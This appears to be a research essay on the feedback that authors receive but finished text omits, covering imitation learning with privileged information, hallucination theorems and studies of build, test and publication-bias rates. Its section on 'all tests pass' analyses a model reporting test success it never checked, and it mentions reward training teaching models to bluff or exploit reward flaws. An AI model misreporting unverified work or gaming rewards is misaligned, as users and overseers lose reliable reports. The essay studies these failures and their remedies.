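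Predicting the text without seeing the feedback adds at most H(F|C) bits to the average loss. H(F|C) is the entropy of the feedback given C, which is the average number of bits needed to record the answers. A predictor that hasn't seen the answers can predict the text under every possible sequence of answers and average the predictions, weighting each by the probability of its sequence. If the true sequence has a weight of one in a thousand, the finished text gets at least a thousandth of the probability that a fully informed predictor would give it, so the loss is at most ten bits higher.

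Twenty pass-or-fail runs have 2²⁰ possible sequences of results, about a million, so they can supply at most 20 bits. This holds even if each run took a week and the programmer thought hard about every failure. If each run was 90% likely to pass, its result supplies 0.47 bits on average, and the limit for all twenty falls to an average of 9.4 bits.

Much of the feedback is not visible in the finished text. The compiler's error message about a missing bracket gave the programmer of the date function new information, but the finished function would have that bracket even if the programmer had never forgotten it. A message showing which of two libraries is installed could determine which one the programmer uses, and a predictor might incur a full bit of loss on that choice.

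An error message can supply more information than a pass or a fail. A message that names one of 40 lines and one of 50 kinds of error carries up to 11 bits, and five messages carry up to 55. In *PROBE* (2026), a comparison of models on coding problems, models repaired their programs more readily from compiler messages than from reports of run-time failures, which may be less informative. The models made particularly good use of the detailed messages from Rust's compiler.

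Mutual information differs from log₂(1/a) because it measures only what a reader with unlimited computation would still have to be told. If an author starts from scratch after each rejection, a reader who knows the compiler's rules learns nothing about the final draft from the log of rejected ones, and needs only computation.

### A measurement with 70/30 odds

A laboratory tests whether a compound slows the growth of cells. Given everything known beforehand, including the methods section, there is a 70% chance that it does. A predictor that gives 70% to "slows" loses 0.51 bits if that is the result and 1.74 bits if it isn't, or 0.88 bits on average. A predictor that gives 99% loses 0.01 bits seven times in ten and 6.6 bits each of the other three times, for an average of about 2.0 bits, twice the loss from giving each result 50%.

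According to the general theory in *On Experiments* (2025), no forecast does better on average than the true odds. The remaining loss is the entropy of the question, and an experiment lowers it by the mutual information between the reading and the thing measured. Here, an experiment that settles the question supplies 0.88 bits, while one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time supplies only 0.46. The author reports the reading even when it is wrong, so a text predictor has to predict the test's errors along with the biology, and its loss on the reported result rises from 0.88 to 0.92 bits.

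An exact figure supplies more bits than a yes or no. If the predictor's forecast for the percentage is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average loss on the nearest whole number is about 6 bits. Knowing enough pharmacology to halve the width of the curve would reduce that loss by one bit.

The predictor loses these bits only once. After the text has stated that the compound slowed growth, the table, the discussion and the closing advice to test higher doses are much easier to predict. Suppose five later sentences each agree with the stated result 98% of the time. Together they add an average of about 0.7 bits of loss on this point, whereas five separate guesses at 70/30 would add 4.4. A model that gave the wrong result a high probability can also predict these later sentences more easily, because the training text has by then given it the true result. During sampling,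 the model continues from whichever result the software drew, and the discussion can be just as coherent.

The same method applies to referees' demands. If someone who knows the field could list ten likely demands, each with an independent 30% chance of being made, learning which ones the referees made supplies at most 8.8 bits. A demand for a new comparison also brings in new measurements, which supply additional bits.

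All of this assumes that published results are a fair sample of laboratory results. Suppose instead that authors publish 90% of the experiments in which the compound works and 30% of those in which it doesn't. If it works in 70 of 100 experiments, 63 positive and 9 negative results are published, so 87.5% of the published results are positive. A model trained on the papers learns to predict 87.5%, which is calibrated for papers. If someone uses it to forecast the next experiment, which still has a 70% chance of success, the average loss is 1.03 bits, slightly worse than the 1 bit lost by forecasting 50%. Further training on papers wouldn't correct the error, because the missing experiments are not in the data. The model would need other evidence about unpublished results.

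### Information that a limited predictor can use

Mutual information assumes a predictor that can compute anything. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead considered the best predictor from a chosen set, such as all networks of a certain size. The usable information in a hint is how much it lowers the best log loss that any predictor in the set can reach. If the set contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

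A message encrypted with RSA contains all the information about its subject that the plain text does, because anyone with the public key and unlimited time could decrypt it. But a reader with limited time and no private key can use almost none of that information. Decryption increases the usable information, whereas in ordinary information theory no computation on a message can add information about its subject. Usable information can also be much greater in one direction than the other. For example, computing the hash of eight letters is easy, but recovering the letters from the hash is much harder.

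The bound of 20 bits for 20 test runs isn't guaranteed for a real model, because averaging over the million possible sequences of answers takes a million predictions and a network has one forward pass per token. The extreme case is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from random bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a fast predictor's loss on such a string is close to one bit per binary digit, although the string's true entropy is only the length of the key. Seeing a 128-bit key could therefore reduce a model's loss on a million-bit string by almost a million bits. Test results rarely work like keys, so the bound is probably a fair guide for ordinary code.

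*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) measures the usable information that one source adds beyond another, which fits the problem of missing feedback. Here that would be the usable information a compiler's message adds for a given model that has already read the context. The value can be negative for a single case, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the model then predicts better by ignoring the hint. A compiler can easily provide such hints. Kjellberg and colleagues note that it reports a syntax error on a file that contains only prose, when the real problem is that the file has no code.

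### Which answer fits which feedback

Most compiling and testing takes little computation, usually seconds on a laptop. A model can lower its loss on text that passed these checks by at least partly simulating the compiler or the running program. When authors redraft from scratch after each failure, the model can gain at most log₂(1/a) bits per text from the check, where a is the probability that a draft passes, so training gives it a weak incentive to learn the simulation.

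Some answers follow from the context but are infeasible to compute, such as the letters that produced a given hash. In principle, a predictor with inference far beyond human ability could eliminate the loss on these answers, but one that can't do the computation can only guess. Finzi and colleagues give hashes and randomly generated access keys in configuration files as examples of data with almost nothing to learn. The output of a program that simulates a chaotic system falls partly into this class. A limited predictor can't compute the system's exact state after a long run, but it can learn how often each kind of state occurs and guess accordingly.

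The context doesn't determine measurements or a referee's taste, so a predictor can do no better than make calibrated guesses about them. Inference can sharpen those guesses. A model that inferred more from the methods section might reach 90/10 odds one way or the other, which would lower its average loss on the cell experiment from 0.88 to 0.47 bits. But if the section doesn't determine the result, no amount of inference from it would bring the loss to zero.

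The class of a piece of feedback can depend on who is predicting it. A programmer can run a ten-minute test suite on a laptop to get the result, but a network may be unable to fit those billions of steps into one pass, and then it can only guess. A single line of text can also mix classes. If a program's documentation states that it sorts a million dates correctly in 3.2 seconds, the correctness follows from the code, but the time had to be measured on a particular machine.

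## What a learner copies when the author knew more than it can see

A model that can't see the feedback an author received predicts best by guessing each possible result as often as it is likely to occur. When the model writes its own text, those guesses become claims. Researchers in imitation learning, the study of how systems learn by copying recorded behaviour, have analysed demonstrators with privileged information, meaning information they had when acting but the learner can't see. This research has mostly used robots and small simulated worlds. But predicting people's text is also a form of copying, and Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, call imitation learning the dominant paradigm for understanding how language models train.

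### Averaging over what the learner can't tell apart

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, consider a student that learns from a teacher. The teacher may see the whole state s of its environment. The student sees only an observation o = f(s), where f removes whatever the student can't perceive, so many different states can look identical to it. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's choices and the student's probabilities, which is log loss under another name. They prove that the best possible student follows the policy

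π_IL(o) = E[π_teach(S) | f(S) = o].

π_teach(S) is the teacher's probabilities for each action in state S. The formula averages these over every state that looks like o to the student, giving more weight to states that come up more often in training. If the teacher goes left in half of those states and right in the other half, the student goes left half the time. Weihs and colleagues call this policy averaging, and call the resulting mismatch between teacher and student the imitation gap. More data doesn't close the gap, because the proposition already describes a student that has minimised its loss perfectly.

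They illustrate the damage with a game called Poisoned Doors. In the four-door version, the first door pays 1 but opens only to a code, which never changes. The other three open freely. Each round, one of those three, chosen at random, pays 2, and the other two lose 2 each. The teacher knows which door pays, so it opens that door every time and earns 2. The student can't tell the three doors apart, so it copies the teacher by opening each a third of the time, and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or −2/3, on average. A player without the teacher's knowledge should learn the code and collect 1 every round. The student gives that plan a probability of zero because the teacher never opens the first door.

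In a second example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only a short distance. Its best plan is to choose an end, walk until that end comes into view, and turn round if the goal isn't there. Instead, it learns to step left or right at random until it sees an end.

Suppose the corridor extends ten squares each way and the student can see one square ahead. The sensible plan is to walk in one direction until the end comes into view, which takes nine steps, and then go to the goal, which is either one or nineteen steps away. This takes 19 steps on average. The student instead walks at random until it sees an end, which takes 81 steps on average, so it needs an average of 91 in all. The teacher never wandered, but the student does because it averages a teacher that always goes left with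 one that always goes right.

Weihs and colleagues trained students on a two-dimensional version of this task, 25 times for each pairing of teacher and student. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher could see as far as they could, and much worse when it could see even slightly further. The largest differences in vision didn't always produce the worst students.

### "All tests pass"

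A programmer runs a test suite, sees every test pass and writes "all tests pass" in the description of the change. The finished text contains the code and the sentence but not the test run. Suppose that 95% of such descriptions report success, 5% report a failure, and nothing earlier in the text distinguishes the two. A learner that predicts this text as well as possible will write "all tests pass" 95% of the time. If only 60% of the learner's own programs pass, 38% of its descriptions will claim a success that didn't happen, and another 3% will report a failure in a program that works. Running the tests would be slower but reliable, and the learner doesn't do it because the text it learned from doesn't contain that step.

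The 95% prediction is exactly right. Its average loss on the sentence is 0.29 bits, and no predictor given the same text can do better. The false claims come from using the predictor to write.

Averaging doesn't make the copy sound unsure, either. The copy doesn't write that the tests probably pass, because few authors who had just seen the result would write that. Leo Gao explains why in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning, and it trains the learner to maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions. If o is what the learner observes and h is what only the demonstrator knew, the learner's probability for an action a is the sum over h of p(h | o) × p(a | o, h). Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to sampling a guess at h and then acting as if h had been observed. The copy therefore reports a guessed test result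 as confidently as someone who had watched the tests run.

Gao is mainly concerned with questions the model fails to ask. A person who knows more about everyday life than the model seldom needs to ask about it, so a model that copies them also seldom asks, and guesses instead. Developers could in principle put everything the person knew into the model's input. But people rely on a great deal they never state, and if developers forget something, the model guesses without any sign that information is missing.

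The problem can arise even when the learner sees everything the author saw. Gao imagines an environment in which using a calculator carries a small penalty. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it copies will use the calculator too rarely, although it sees the same numbers they did. Similarly, a model that copies a programmer who can tell at a glance that a short function is correct would skip compiling even when it can't tell. A model that knows more than its demonstrators will instead collect information it doesn't need and then make decisions as poor as theirs. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the model.

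Gao's use of "miscalibrated" is consistent with log loss pushing a model towards calibration, and with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are well calibrated on short answers. A base model's probabilities can match how often authors write each sentence even when a sentence expresses far more confidence than the model has grounds for. A more serious weakness is that Gao attributes the false statements of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to this mechanism without an experiment to distinguish it from others, such as a model having learned some facts badly. He also expects the problem to persist in superhuman models. That follows if the missing information can't be inferred from the page, but a model that could work out the test results from its code would not need to average over possible results.

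### When copying works anyway

Privileged information doesn't always harm a learner. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test for when it does. Their first example uses drone footage of highway traffic. The footage shows the position and speed of each car, and a learner tries to copy how the drivers accelerate. The drivers also react to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the drivers always choose correctly and score 1, while a learner that perfectly reproduces their behaviour, given what the footage shows, scores 0.5.

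To apply the test, one draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then deletes the arrows leading out of the action. Zhang and colleagues prove that if some set of variables the learner can see blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome, the learner can match the demonstrator's results by copying how the demonstrator acts given those variables. They also prove that if no such set exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee a match, but they show that a learner can sometimes still succeed by also using the frequencies in the data.

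Copying meets the criterion when the learner sees everything the demonstrator acted on. It also meets the criterion if the tail light influences the drivers but makes no difference to how well they do. Programmers who follow a company style guide when naming variables have information that a model lacks, but the guide doesn't affect whether the program works, so a copy that varies its names at the usual rates works just as well. Copying fails the criterion when the learner can't see a test result that determines both what the author writes and whether the sentence is true.

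*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy and colleagues, 2022) studies a demonstrator who knows a context that the learner can't see, such as the rules of the environment, and that stays fixed for a whole episode. A learner that takes the history into account may be able to infer the context as the episode goes on and then act as the demonstrator would. Similarly, once a long paper has stated its result, a model may be able to use that result to predict the rest of the text.

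When a model writes text instead of predicting it, the preceding text is its own work. Suppose half of all programmers have version 1 of a library installed and half have version 2, and each writes calls that suit their version. In the training text, a first call in the style of version 2 proves that the author had version 2. A model writing a new program picks a style by chance. If it picks version 2, it treats its own first call as the same proof and writes the rest for version 2. The program is consistent, but it fails for the half of users who have version 1.

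Letting the learner act and see what happens is part of the remedy. In the library example, one error message would settle the question. According to *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025), work on fixed hidden contexts relies on a demonstrator who can answer questions during training, a simulator, or both. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends the analysis to contexts that change during an episode and derives a limit on the gap.

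Shao and colleagues work only from a fixed set of recordings, and they add a second hidden influence that even the demonstrator can't see. In their example, airline staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the data omits. The recorded prices also vary with operating costs that the staff didn't know at the time. The best a learner can do about the seasons and events is the usual average over the possibilities the history leaves open. Plain copying does worse because it also attributes the effect of the costs to the staff's judgement.

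Their solution uses older parts of the history, from before the current disturbance began, to separate the two influences. It assumes that disturbances fade after a known number of steps and add to the chosen action. Without some such assumptions, you generally can't recover the demonstrator's policy from recordings. Laboratory papers contain similar disturbances, such as an incubator that ran warm for a week unnoticed. But a disturbance doesn't add to a sentence the way it adds to a price, so the method doesn't carry over directly to text.

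### Rewards, and a price for finding out

If copying can't teach the learner to open the first door, it needs another training signal, and Weihs and colleagues use reward. Their method, ADVISOR, trains an extra copy of the student by imitation alone and compares its actions with the teacher's. The main student imitates the teacher where the two closely match. Elsewhere, the student must be missing something the teacher knew, so it learns from reward instead.

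On Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR scored 1, the same as the safe policy. Imitation alone scored −0.59, and combinations of imitation and ordinary reward training scored −0.17. Reward training alone scored 0, since an agent acting at random almost never enters a whole code correctly. ADVISOR probably succeeds because the teacher can still guide the student's actions once the student has chosen the first door. But the method needs a reward, and Weihs and colleagues left its use on natural language to later work.

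Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, trained language models with a privileged teacher. Their agents played a text game set in a household, with tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The teacher, GPT-4o, had access to the location of every object and corrected the agent's mistakes. It was told not to reveal this information, but it could, for example, suggest looking in places where mugs usually are. The agent, built on the much smaller Llama3-8B, raised its success rate on unfamiliar games from 65.7% to 91.8%, without any hidden information during the test.

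Success depended on how freely the teacher used its knowledge. The rate was 73.1% with a teacher that used very little of it, 91% with a balanced one, and 5.2% with one that used too much, whose corrections made sense only to someone who already knew where things were. This is the imitation gap in a language model, though in a game whose rules and rewards are much simpler than those of programming or research.

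When nobody can supply a reward, one alternative is to specify in advance the penalty for exploring. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, use a puzzle with two doors. One hides gold worth 10, and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. Listening has a penalty of 1 and, in the simplest version, always reveals the tiger. The demonstrator already knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. Ignoring a small discount for delay, a learner that copies the demonstrator picks a door at random and loses 45 on average, while an agent that listens first earns 9.

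The recordings can't show that listening carries only a small penalty, because the demonstrator never listened, and an action that never appears could carry any penalty. Vuorio and colleagues infer from the recordings what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, then add a prior, an explicit assumption about the penalties for the missing actions. The agent weighs the penalty for listening against its uncertainty and listens when this is worthwhile. For a model that writes software, the prior would assign a small penalty to the minute spent running the tests and a much larger one to a false report of success. The method needs a simulator and someone to choose sensible penalties.

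Gao also favours reward training as a partial remedy, because a model that is consistently overconfident receives less reward. How well this works depends on what the reward measures, and Gao warns that a model may exploit flaws in it. He suggests a penalty that would be small for correcting the model's confidence and large for other changes.

### Why a good predictor states falsehoods

The same averaging occurs with facts that the author knew. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider sentences such as one saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. The writer knew this was true, but a reader could not deduce it from other texts. Kalai and Vempala assume training data with no errors and at most one such fact in each document, and a model that writes without a prompt.

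Their argument starts with Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. The chance that the next item will be new is about the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If half of the lunch reports in the training data occur only once, about half of future reports will be new. A calibrated model therefore has to give about half of its probability to lunches that aren't in the training data. But it can't distinguish the few true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods. The rate of false statements is then at least the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small.

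Kalai and Vempala remark that even an ideal, superintelligent model should make errors about arbitrary facts if its goal is predictive accuracy. They find no statistical reason for errors about systematic facts, such as arithmetic, or about facts repeated in the training data, such as the titles of published articles. By that division, whether a program compiles is systematic, while how long one test run took is arbitrary.

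The theorem's most important assumption is regularity, meaning that after training, every unseen statement is about equally likely to turn up as a fact. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this fails for people with predictable eating habits, and a model that learned those habits might make fewer errors. Their simplest bound also requires that unseen statements be equally likely to appear in text, on average. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this condition the bound weakens as the corpus grows and eventually becomes uninformative. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for every right one, that happens after a few hundred documents.

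In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to errors of every kind by using a language model to classify statements as valid or invalid. They mix true statements from the training text with an equal share of random plausible errors. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors.

Suppose the judge accepts a tenth of the errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/E, so they make up at least a tenth of what it writes. Suppose the judge also rejects true statements that account for a tenth of the training text. A calibrated model must then put about a tenth of its probability on statements below that threshold. If true statements are few compared with errors, the true ones below the threshold can hold very little of this probability, so most of it goes to errors. The judge is wrong about 10%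 of the mixture, and the model writes errors at least about 20% of the time. In general, the rate of errors in writing is at least twice the rate of errors in judging, minus corrections for miscalibration and for the ratio of true statements to errors. The doubling disappears when only two answers are possible, such as "pass" and "fail".

The extension covers mistakes that aren't caused by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, although the question contained everything needed to answer it. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and answered 1. Similarly, a model that can't distinguish a working function from a nearly identical broken one would write broken functions, even though the code determines what the compiler reports.

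The framework doesn't fully account for unsupported claims, because it covers only whether a statement is true. If a model writes "all tests pass" without running the tests, and they would have passed, the statement counts as valid. Someone relying on the report would still want to know that nobody had run them.

Neither theorem makes falsehoods inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never state a falsehood, though it would predict text very badly. They blame the persistence of confident errors after further training on the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 points from guessing and none from abstaining. They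 propose telling the model that it will lose, say, nine points for a mistake, which makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. At 60%, guessing would then lose three points on average. Their case about grading rests on an argument about incentives, not an experiment, and doesn't measure how much of the problem grading causes.

### Models that aren't perfect imitators

Policy averaging describes a learner that has fully minimised its loss and can represent any policy that depends only on what it can see. A real network falls short on both counts. It may confuse two programs that a careful reader could tell apart, and then it averages over more than its missing information requires. The proposition determines the best policy once we know which situations look the same to the learner, but it doesn't tell us which ones look the same to a given network. It therefore can't predict how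 large the gap will be on finished code or papers.

Training also goes beyond imitation. Rewards can teach a model to check its work, as in Poisoned Doors, or to bluff, as in tests that never reward abstaining. Once such training changes a model's original probabilities, the theorems about calibrated predictors no longer apply. Imitation also changes when developers train on records of agents at work. In those records, the command that runs the tests and its output come before the report of success. A model trained on them gets the same information the demonstrator had, so it can learn to run the tests as well as write about them.

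## How much authors rely on compilers, experiments and reviewers

What a model misses in a finished text depends on how often the author consulted a compiler, experiment, reviewer or other outside source, and how much the answers changed the text. Researchers can count consultations by recording programmers at work. Changes are harder to measure because researchers need the text from both before and after each answer. Most studies measure either consultations or changes, but not both.

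### Failed builds

Programmers usually have to build a program before it can run, which means compiling the source files and joining the results into something the computer can execute. In *Programmers’ Build Errors*, Seo, Sadowski and colleagues (2014) analysed 26.6 million builds that thousands of Google developers ran on a central system over nine months. That is roughly 140,000 builds each working day, or several per developer on average.

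The median build failure rate was 38.4% among C++ developers and 28.5% among Java developers, and the median failure took five minutes to fix in C++ and twelve in Java. The failure rates differed partly because Java developers tended to use editors that catch many mistakes during typing, while C++ developers tended to use plain text editors and relied on the compiler to catch them. Editor warnings also give the author outside feedback, but a count of builds leaves them out.

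Rabbani, Harvey and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting “Programmers’ Build Errors” in the Visual Studio Context*, repeated the analysis on 13,300 builds by users of Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming editor. They found that 13.2% of the builds failed, the median developer's failure rate was 9.2%, and the median fix took 2.7 minutes. One user built the same component 22 times in eight hours and failed every time. They couldn't determine why these failure rates were so much lower than Google's, but Visual Studio may catch more errors before a build, and Google's builds are far larger. There is no single acceptance rate for code that people write, since the median developer's share of builds that pass ranges from about 62% to 91% across these three groups.

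These rates also understate what the compiler contributes to a whole program, because programmers build after small edits. Suppose a Java programmer writes a file in ten steps, and each step has a 28.5% chance of breaking the build. The chance that all ten build the first time is 3.5%. A predictor that had learned the programmer's habits but not the compiler's rules would lose 4.8 bits on the finished file, compared with 0.5 bits if the file took one step.

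### Tests and debuggers

A program that builds may still do the wrong thing, so programmers write tests, short pieces of code that run part of the program and check the result. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) recorded 2,443 programmers over two and a half years, using plugins for four programming editors. In projects with tests that the editor could run, programmers ran at least one test in only 8% of 59,198 sessions. In those sessions, they ran tests 15 times on average. Most runs covered a single test, and half finished within half a second.

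In the paper's results, 57.4% of the 70,951 test runs failed, although its discussion gives 65%. A failure could mean that the code didn't compile, crashed or gave a wrong answer. Of the tests that programmers eventually got to pass, they fixed half within about four minutes and three quarters within 15. This failure rate doesn't mean that most new code is wrong, because programmers often rerun a broken test by itself after it fails, and a quarter of the tests caused about three quarters of the failures.

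The table compares the failure rates. Its last column gives the average information in one pass-or-fail answer for someone who knows only how often such runs fail. The build rates are for the median developer, and the test rate covers all runs.

| Kind of run | Share that failed | Median time to fix | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ builds at Google | 38.4% | 5 minutes | 0.96 bits |
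| Java builds at Google | 28.5% | 12 minutes | 0.86 bits |
| Visual Studio builds | 9.2% | 2.7 minutes | 0.44 bits |
| Test runs in four editors | 57.4% | 3.7 minutes | 0.98 bits |

Leaving error messages aside, fifteen test runs could therefore supply up to about 15 bits. Fifteen runs of one test that keeps failing supply less, since a test that has just failed will probably fail again unless something has changed.

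Some test results depend on more than the code. Beller and colleagues found that, on average, 12% of a project's tests gave different results even though no file in the project had changed. Common causes include programs that wait for an outside service and tests that depend on the order in which they run. Even with a perfect simulation of the source code, predicting such a result would require knowing the state of the machine.

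Programmers also use a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that they can inspect its variables. Beller, Spruit and colleagues (2018), in *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers*, recorded 458 programmers for about two months in 2016. Of the time they were active in the editor, the programmers spent 48.6% reading code, 23.4% typing, 13.7% debugging and 0.5% running tests. Time is a poor measure of how much information each activity gave them, because a half-second test run can show that a conclusion drawn from an hour's reading is wrong.

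Both studies miss a lot of feedback. The testing study left out tests that programmers ran from the command line or on a shared server. The debugging study couldn't detect the oldest method, which is to add a line that prints a variable's value, run the program, read the output and delete the line. In a separate survey of 176 developers, 71.6% said they used print statements. The 8% and 13.7% figures therefore underestimate how much programmers rely on running their code.

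Asking programmers how they work isn't a good substitute for watching them. In the survey, 81.3% said they used their editor's debugger, but only 28.8% of the recorded group started one. The groups were different, and some people took part for only a few days, which explains some of the gap. The testing study compared people's estimates with their own behaviour. They thought they spent about half their time on tests, but they spent 28%.

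### What the programmer already expected

A record of failed builds doesn't show how many of the failures surprised anyone. A person who identified as one of the Google study's authors wrote on Slashdot (2014) that a failed build isn't necessarily bad. A programmer might change how a function is called, compile the program knowing that the build will fail, and use the error messages to find every place that needs the same change.

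Programmers also plan some test failures. In test-driven development, they write and run a test before writing the code that would pass it. Beller and colleagues found strict test-driven development in only 2.2% of sessions with test runs, so these planned failures can't account for much of the 57.4%.

Expectations also affect which tests programmers run. The more they edited a test, the more often they ran it (a correlation of 0.65), while editing the program itself was less strongly correlated with running tests (0.39). Beller and colleagues suggest that developers often skip a test run because they think the change can't have broken anything. Some developers told them that they "sometimes know the result" in advance. If programmers mainly run the tests they are unsure about, the recorded runs are more informative than a random selection would be, and many of the skipped runs would have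 told them little.

The plugins recorded each run and its result, but not what the programmer expected. Someone who is 99% sure a build will pass gets 0.08 bits of information from it on average, while someone who thinks the odds are even gets one bit. The two builds look identical in the record. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask for a prediction before every run, which would change how people work.

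A model also needs to predict only the repaired text, and the repair is often small. For *DeepDelta*, Mesbah, Rice and colleagues collected build errors at Google and the edits that fixed them. They observed that repairs for any one class of error usually follow a pattern and are "highly mechanical". A missing import or a misspelt name takes one line to fix, and that line appears many times in the correct code a model is trained on. Even a programmer whose builds fail a third of the time may therefore end up with a file very close to the first draft.

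Readers see far fewer errors in finished code than its authors did while writing it. On Travis CI, a service that builds and tests code after programmers upload it, only 4% of Java builds failed because of failing tests, according to figures that Beller and colleagues cite. Google Research's *Safely repairing broken builds with ML* explains that a build error blocks a programmer from submitting a change, so the company's shared code has already passed that check. Google does keep some record of these errors, and its researchers trained a repair model on sequences of code snapshots and build logs, from the moment a build broke to the moment someone fixed it.

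### AI assistants and agents

The studies of builds, tests and debuggers predate chatbots. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) used newer records from JetBrains, which makes programming editors. They compared 400 people who used its AI assistant every month from April to October 2024 with 400 who never used it, and followed both groups from October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

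Over the two years, AI users' typing grew by an average of 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Their deletions, which include undo commands, grew by 102 a month, compared with about 8, and the finished file contains none of what they deleted. The number of debugging sessions non-users started fell by about half a session a month, while there was no clear trend among AI users. AI users also returned to the editor from other windows more often over time, while non-users did so less.

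It isn't clear why the groups differ. People chose whether to use the assistant, and Sergeyuk and colleagues don't claim that it caused the changes. A programmer might start a debugger because there are more bugs or because they are being more careful, and might switch windows to search documentation or check email. The telemetry also doesn't show whether AI users rely more on feedback in total, because they may ask the assistant questions that they would once have answered by running the program.

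An agent's work is easier to record, since its commands and the replies are all text. *AgentLogs* (2026) collects 635,886 sessions in which agents worked on popular GitHub projects. Nearly all the sessions used GitHub's own Copilot agent. They contain about 28.5 million tool calls, roughly 45 each. These include viewing and editing files, running commands and posting comments, so only some test anything. The finished change an agent submits doesn't show which files the agent read, which commands it ran, whether it ran the tests, or how it responded when they failed.

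*SWE-chat* (2026) covers agents that work alongside people. Developers opt in by installing a logging tool, and by September 2026 the collection contained more than 229,000 user requests and about 2 million tool calls, roughly nine per request. An agent that writes down its reasoning may state what it expects before it runs a command. Where the log includes that reasoning, researchers can compare the expectation with the result, which they can't do with a record of a person's keystrokes. However, people who volunteer to have their work logged in public projects may not be typical, and researchers can't learn from either collection how people worked when they wrote older code.

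### Experiments that never reach print

A programmer's failed drafts disappear, but the program usually gets finished, whereas a scientific paper may never be published if the result is disappointing. Journals introduced Registered Reports to prevent this. Referees review the plan of the study, and the journal decides whether to publish the study, before anyone knows the result.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports in psychology that they knew of by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. With only 71 reports, the 44% could be off by about 12 points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the 52-point gap.

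If the hypotheses were equally good in both groups and every positive result were published, scientists would have to publish only about one negative result in thirty to raise the share of positive results from 44% to 96%. They probably publish more than that, because the groups may differ. Authors may choose the new format for riskier ideas or for repeating earlier studies that they doubt. Scheel and colleagues consider reduced publication bias, fewer false positives or both a plausible explanation, but their comparison doesn't separate these causes.

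*Positive result rates in psychology*, Scheel's earlier summary of the comparison, gives another reason for suspicion. Psychology studies often have low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. If every hypothesis in a field were true but the average study had a power of 50%, only half of the studies would find support. Low-powered studies can't find support 96% of the time unless something removes or alters the negative results.

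Negative results go missing in several ways. If an author leaves a study in a drawer or a journal rejects it, the text never appears. An author can also try several analyses of the same data and report one that worked, which critics call p-hacking. With five independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 23%. This is the same procedure as redrafting a program until it compiles, and the paper omits the failed attempts in the same way. But failed drafts don't change whether the final program compiles, while each extra analysis makes a significant result weaker evidence.

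Some authors write the hypothesis after seeing the result, a practice known as HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"). The introduction then reveals the result before the paper reports it. A model trained on such papers can predict from the wording of the hypothesis that the data will support it, and will nearly always be right, without using any knowledge of psychology. In a Registered Report, the authors have to commit to the hypothesis before they have the data, so the introduction can't reveal the result, though the abstract, which they write later, still can.

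A model that gave 96% to "supported" would lose about 0.24 bits on average on this question in ordinary papers. On the Registered Reports it would lose 2.6 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for tossing a coin. An ordinary paper's finding therefore gives little information to a reader who knows how the literature works, even though the experiment may have been very informative to the person who ran it. The size of an effect, or a detail nobody had a stake in, may still be hard to predict.

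Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits could measure the filter directly in *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) because they had a full list of 221 survey experiments, published and unpublished, that an American programme had run for researchers whose proposals had passed peer review. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up. Most of the loss happened before submission, because researchers expected a null result to be hard to publish or lost interest in it.

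Failed experiments also seem to be common in laboratories. In an online survey of 1,576 researchers that *Nature* published in 2016, more than 70% said they had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment, and more than half had failed to reproduce one of their own. People with a bad experience were probably more likely to respond, and the survey didn't count how many experiments each person had run.

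### From preprint to journal

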